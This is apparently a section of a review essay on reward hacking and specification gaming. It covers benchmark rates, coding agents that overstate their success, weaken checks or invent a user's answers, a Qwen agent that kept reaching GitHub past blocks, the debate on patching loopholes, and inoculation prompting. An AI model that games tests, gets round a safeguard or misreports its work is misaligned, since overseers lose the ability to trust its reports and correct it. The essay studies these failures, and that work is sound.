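*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews the recent evidence. Rogero concludes that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do it more often. He wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, which might have been expected to make a stronger claim about frequency.

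Newer exploits plainly take more steps and more knowledge of the test than older ones, though nobody has a common scale for comparing their sophistication. The boat repeated a movement that happened to score well. By March 2026, Rogero reports, Claude Opus 4.6 would sometimes work out which benchmark it was taking and look for the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models wrote out a rationale in 72% of the episodes in which they gamed the task.

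Rates are harder to interpret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, as Rogero describes it, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. That figure applies to only one model on one unfinished set of tasks. Rogero also cites an analysis by the software company Cursor, which found that more capable models generally gamed more, except for OpenAI's GPT models.

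Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Thaman found that models which behave well on standard tasks may start gaming again on harder versions, and Rogero reports that METR found something similar. If so, a better model may game less than its predecessors on last year's tasks but just as much in practice, because people give it harder work.

### Gaming in ordinary use

All these rates come from tests, and several of the tests made cheating the only way to succeed. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers real work instead. The researchers used a language model to judge whether agents in 8,600 coding sessions had overstated their success or weakened checks on their work without permission. The sessions came from the researchers' own use of coding agents and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. In *SWE-chat*,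 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case of overstated success and 1.9% a severe case of weakened checks.

In one session, an agent had to ask a user sixteen questions about a design, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned nothing. The agent invented the user's answers and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. This is close to the test with the empty file, where models made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. At least some of the behavior researchers see in artificial settings also happens in real work.

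The 2% figures have several limitations. One user's sessions account for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit rules for review. People also used different models for different work, so we can't tell from the sample whether stronger models behave worse. And some cases aren't specification gaming, because an agent that skips a required review has broken its instructions rather than satisfied them literally.

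A link to training is still plausible. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the current misbehaviour to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, where graders have trouble checking the work. The author suspects unconscious habits more than deliberate sabotage. On that account, an agent that overstates its success to a user is repeating what once earned it a good score. This is only a suspicion, and the Transluce transcripts can't confirm it because they don't show how the models were trained.

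The scale objection still has some force because most measured cases are tests, and most of the larger studies are about code. Programming may be unusually prone to gaming, since developers often train models on coding problems that a computer can grade. In the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, reasoning training raised gaming by an average of 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others. They suggest the 43% figure might rise as developers extend this training to other kinds of work. Until somebody measures that, the rates for coding agents are a poor guide to how often an AI system would game its objective in a hospital or a traffic control centre.

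## Judging the objection that the loopholes are easily fixed

Most entries on the list seem to have an obvious fix. OpenAI could have rewarded the boat for progress round the course, and the test of the sorting program could have checked that the output contained the original numbers. Developers also test systems before they deploy them, and some now look for loopholes on purpose. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, describes how its developers attacked their own graders with submissions built to earn reward without doing the work. The finished graders rebuild each program from source, run it under an account that can't write to the score file, and give zero if any declared test fails to run. If such care is enough, the list is mostly a record of debugging, and the claim that specification gaming resists patches is wrong.

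### The case for patching

The best-known version of the objection comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. His 2019 opinion piece with Tony Zador, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, set off a public argument with Stuart Russell. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere.

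LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a machine. Designers would put safeguard terms in the objective and keep a way to add new ones when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, as societies do with laws. Leaving these out would be like building a car without brakes. He hoped both sides accepted that designers can't foresee everything. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clickthroughs and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

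Russell said the example supported his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. Both men seem right about Facebook. The company could change the objective, but did so only after the objective had operated on an enormous scale. They disagree about how much harm a bad objective can do before somebody corrects it. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, added that mistakes by more powerful systems do more harm and leave less time to react.

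*Chaining the evil genie*, a forum essay by the pseudonymous titotal (2022), criticizes a common way of arguing against patches, in which one person proposes a constraint, another finds a loophole, and they repeat this until the first gives up. titotal points out that this proves little unless each loophole is about as easy to use as the last. If the chance of an AI takeover is 99% under the original goal, 90% after one constraint and 80% after the next, patching is working and the designer should continue. In titotal's own attempt at patching, a machine must make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any death or shortening lives by more than ten years.

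This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one surviving loophole defeats a whole set of constraints. But titotal is writing about takeovers, which are hard to carry out, while most specification gaming is easy. Deleting a test takes less work than fixing a program, so a constraint that makes cheating twice as much work may still leave it the easier option. The cap on paperclips also doesn't remove the incentive in the cauldron example, where a machine with a capped score kept building helpers to make success more certain. titotal relies on the time limit and the ban on deaths to contain that incentive.

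### Why the next solution may be bad too

Krakovna has replied that, in her experience, people shown one example tend to say the designer could just close the loophole, but find this less convincing after seeing 50, because loopholes that look obvious in hindsight are much harder to list in advance. That is a fair point about foresight, but the 50 examples come from many separate projects, so no single designer had to anticipate them all. Evidence that loopholes are hard to patch would have to come from following one system through several repairs.

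Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a reason to expect trouble from a series of patches. If designers penalize the highest-scoring option, whatever made it score well probably makes similar options score well too. In the entry's example, an AI with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. When its programmers penalize that, it moves to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on their list, and later to paying humans to administer heroin. Between patches it goes back to telling jokes and taking out the garbage, so each patch seems to have worked until the AI becomes capable enough to consider something new.

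The programmers might need many patches. Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 98, a new drug 97 and jokes 20. A penalty of 100 on heroin makes cocaine the highest-scoring option. The AI chooses jokes only once penalties cover every option that scores more than 20. One patch would have been enough if jokes had scored second-highest.

Arbital argues that the problem should recur under three conditions: the system is searching for whatever satisfies a criterion, the space of options is too rich for designers to describe every option similar to the one they are banning, and the system lacks an exact definition of what the designers value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since anyone can check every square. Chess fails the third, because a program can identify a won game exactly, even though nobody can list all the good moves.

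Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the entry that people will probably never build a system that maximizes something minus ad hoc penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". He agreed with the argument but expected reasonable researchers to be working on other designs. Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement, but suggested that they might differ on whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options, which he thought they would. He guessed that Christiano had in mind approval-directed agents, which choose actions by how highly an overseer would rate them, and bet that these would also turn out to be maximizers once somebody worked out the design.

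LeCun dismissed the problem because he thought safeguard terms would work, whereas Christiano thought they would fail so obviously that nobody sensible would depend on them.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. When its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and so on through the colours. Armstrong proposes that the robot should treat these patches as examples and learn what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. He leaves open whether a machine could generalize from rules like "Don't vacuum the cat" to not imprisoning children, and whether it might learn to manipulate people instead.

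A commenter warned that the simplest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one. If people give reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits every example the machine has been given. Armstrong later said in the comments that he no longer really agreed with his post.

### A repair that covers every loop

One repair for reward shaping comes with a proof. Russell, LeCun's opponent in 2019, was an author of the 1999 paper that supplied it, with Andrew Ng and Daishi Harada. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on that paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at its goal. A designer who wants to speed up learning adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn

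(−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1

and the bicycle can repeat this forever. The example is based on a real experiment, in which a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. (The list's short description says that it circled the goal.)

Potential-based shaping avoids this by paying only the change in each position's potential, written Φ. Imagine a boat that laps a lagoon past four buoys, A, B, C and D, with potentials 0, 4, 7 and 2:

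| Leg | Change in potential | Bonus that ignores losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 4 − 0 = +4 | +4 |
| B to C | 7 − 4 = +3 | +3 |
| C to D | 2 − 7 = −5 | 0 |
| D to A | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Whole lap | 0 | +7 |

With the faulty bonus, a hundred laps earn 700 points. With potentials they earn nothing, and this doesn't depend on the numbers. If the boat passes through positions s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and later reward counts in full, the added reward is

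[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. A lap ends where it began, so the two remaining terms also cancel and the total is zero. If every race eventually stops in a final state with potential 0, the added reward over a whole race is −Φ(s₀), whatever the boat did. This adds the same constant to every policy's total reward, so it can't change which policy is best.

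When reward is discounted by a factor γ per step, the added reward for a move from s to s′ becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that individual moves around a loop can still earn positive added reward. But the discounted total of the added reward is the same for every policy from a given start, so an agent can't increase it by looping.

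This patch works because the designer can describe the entire class of failures in one equation, so it also covers similar loops. However, it preserves the best policy under the original reward even if that reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, OpenAI used the game's own score as the objective, and the targets were part of that score. The theorem would have helped only if the researchers had started with a reward for finishing and added the targets as hints.

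### When training continues after the patch

Other repairs have gone less well. In an anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected, Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the faster ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, so he gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to run their faster code only some of the time, and some of them passed the test. Ofria eventually succeeded by monitoring copying rates in the normal environment.

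LeCun also wanted objectives to have a trainable part, so that people could teach machines how to behave. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera had such a part, a reward learned from people's judgements. A second camera might have exposed the trick, but the reward would still have depended on what the evaluators could see.

The best recent example is in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained a coding agent to fix bugs in old versions of real software projects. The agent could often look up the true fix in the project's later history, so the team removed the branches, tags and links that led there. As the agent became more capable later in training, it learned to reconnect its copy to the code-hosting site GitHub or download the project again.

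Cutting off the network would have stopped legitimate work such as installing packages. The team instead blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent why. According to the report, manual inspection then confirmed that the gaming was "effectively eliminated". The agent also learned to work for longer, and its average number of turns rose from 50 to 130.

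The episode supports both sides. The first patch failed as Yudkowsky predicted, because the agent reached the same answers by a similar method, while the second apparently worked. But the second is a text filter, which a command that assembled the link from two pieces might get past, and the report gives no rate of gaming after the filter was added. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a follow-up from the same team, lists other shortcuts open to such agents, including searching the web for the fix and changing the expected outputs of the tests. The Qwen blocker is also fairly close to the design that Christiano thought nobody sensible would rely on, though training a coding model has much lower stakes than what he had in mind.

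The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, says that the company applied the standard fix for the same leak to its training environments and repeatedly confirmed that its model did no reward hacking. Either Xiaomi's training never pushed the model towards the routes that Qwen's agent found, or its checks missed the model using them. The report doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

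According to Rogero, in the run-up to the Hugging Face incident OpenAI patched an internal system that its agents had used to exchange messages, and within days the agents found another way to use it.

### Patches tested on finished models

A patch is easier to keep in place when nobody is training the model against it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 finished models on multi-step jobs such as analysing logs and speeding up code. Every job had an honest solution as well as shortcuts. One job was to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the grader had left nearby and copied them in two steps.

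Thaman then hardened the environments by restricting file access, protecting the grading code, checking each step and randomizing intermediate outputs. Across all models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. o3 did the log task without an exploit once it could no longer access the answer file.

This result is about the best available support for the objection. The changes were technically simple, and Thaman says the unhardened setup matched common practice. After the patch, the next-best strategy was usually the intended one. But Thaman's detection rules may miss new kinds of exploit, so the 0.8% is a lower bound, and no model had a chance to learn how to get around the new defences. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve, unless evaluators keep revising it.

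Harder work brought some of the gaming back. Thaman made versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but with the same shortcuts. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. None of the 13 models gamed less on the harder tasks, and these seven all gamed more:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
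| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two newest Claude models are too small to be significant individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is significant. A shortcut that isn't worth taking on an easy task can become worth taking when the intended solution gets longer, even though the loophole is unchanged.

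The easiest fix to try is asking the model not to cheat. METR tested this in June 2025 on a task where the original prompt led to gaming in 80% of runs. Rogero reports that adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, while "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. A longer message, which said the work would help Alzheimer's research and asked the model not to take shortcuts, also lowered it to 70%. Asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95%.

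Rogero's table doesn't include the number of runs. A rate of exactly 95% requires at least 20 runs, and with 20 runs per prompt, the drop from 80% to 70% would be a difference of only two runs. The safest reading is that none of the four instructions came close to solving the problem. The results also make Armstrong's idea look less promising, since the difficulty probably wasn't that the model had never learned the general concept of cheating.

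Instructions had a larger effect in *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025), which tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four short scenarios. The prompts ranged from telling the models to win at all costs to asking them not to cheat, and the models' behaviour was highly sensitive to the wording.

### Allowing the hack during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole open and instead changes the instructions in the training data so that they ask for the bad behaviour. In one experiment from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When each training prompt explicitly asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later gamed less under normal prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote correct solutions more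 often than before training, even though every training example was a hack.

The proposed explanation is that a model trained this way learns to follow an odd instruction rather than to cheat without being asked. Small changes in wording can weaken the method. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples.

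Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning later in 2025. Its researchers had found that models that learned to game coding tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling models during training that the gaming was acceptable largely prevented this increase in deception and sabotage.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. By the end of training, the inoculated models were still gaming nearly all the time, but they scored about the same on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to game. So in this setting, inoculation limits the damage from gaming without making the reward harder to game. They also cite another team's replication, which found no measurable benefit.

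They then tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model passed their tests of whether it had absorbed this belief, even under hostile questioning. After reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than models with no inoculation, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs against 0.25 to 0.36. This weakens the argument that developers will catch problems by testing first, because the patch had passed its tests.

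*Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that common interventions can hide wider misbehaviour, so a model may look safe until a particular context triggers that misbehaviour. Rogero counts this among the known gaps in inoculation prompting and says Anthropic recommends the method only as one defence among several.

### Lower rates in newer models

Some developers seem to be reducing the problem. In Thaman's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed 3.9% of standard tasks, while its successors Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gamed none, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 1.3%. Zhong and colleagues also found less cheating in newer Claude models, on tasks where cheating was the only way to pass. The decline appears on two benchmarks with different designs, which supports LeCun's view that developers can correct bad behaviour once they notice it.

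The trend isn't steady, though. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gamed only 0.6% of Thaman's standard tasks, so the rate rose in one generation before it fell in the next. At OpenAI, it rose from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for the later o3. Thaman links higher rates to training that relied mostly on reinforcement learning for reasoning. A year later, according to Rogero, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set of software tasks. Falling rates can also mislead, because penalizing the visible signs of gaming can teach a model to hide it.

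A low rate on one benchmark may not carry over to another, either. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Thaman's sandbox had no internet connection, so models tested there couldn't look up solutions online.
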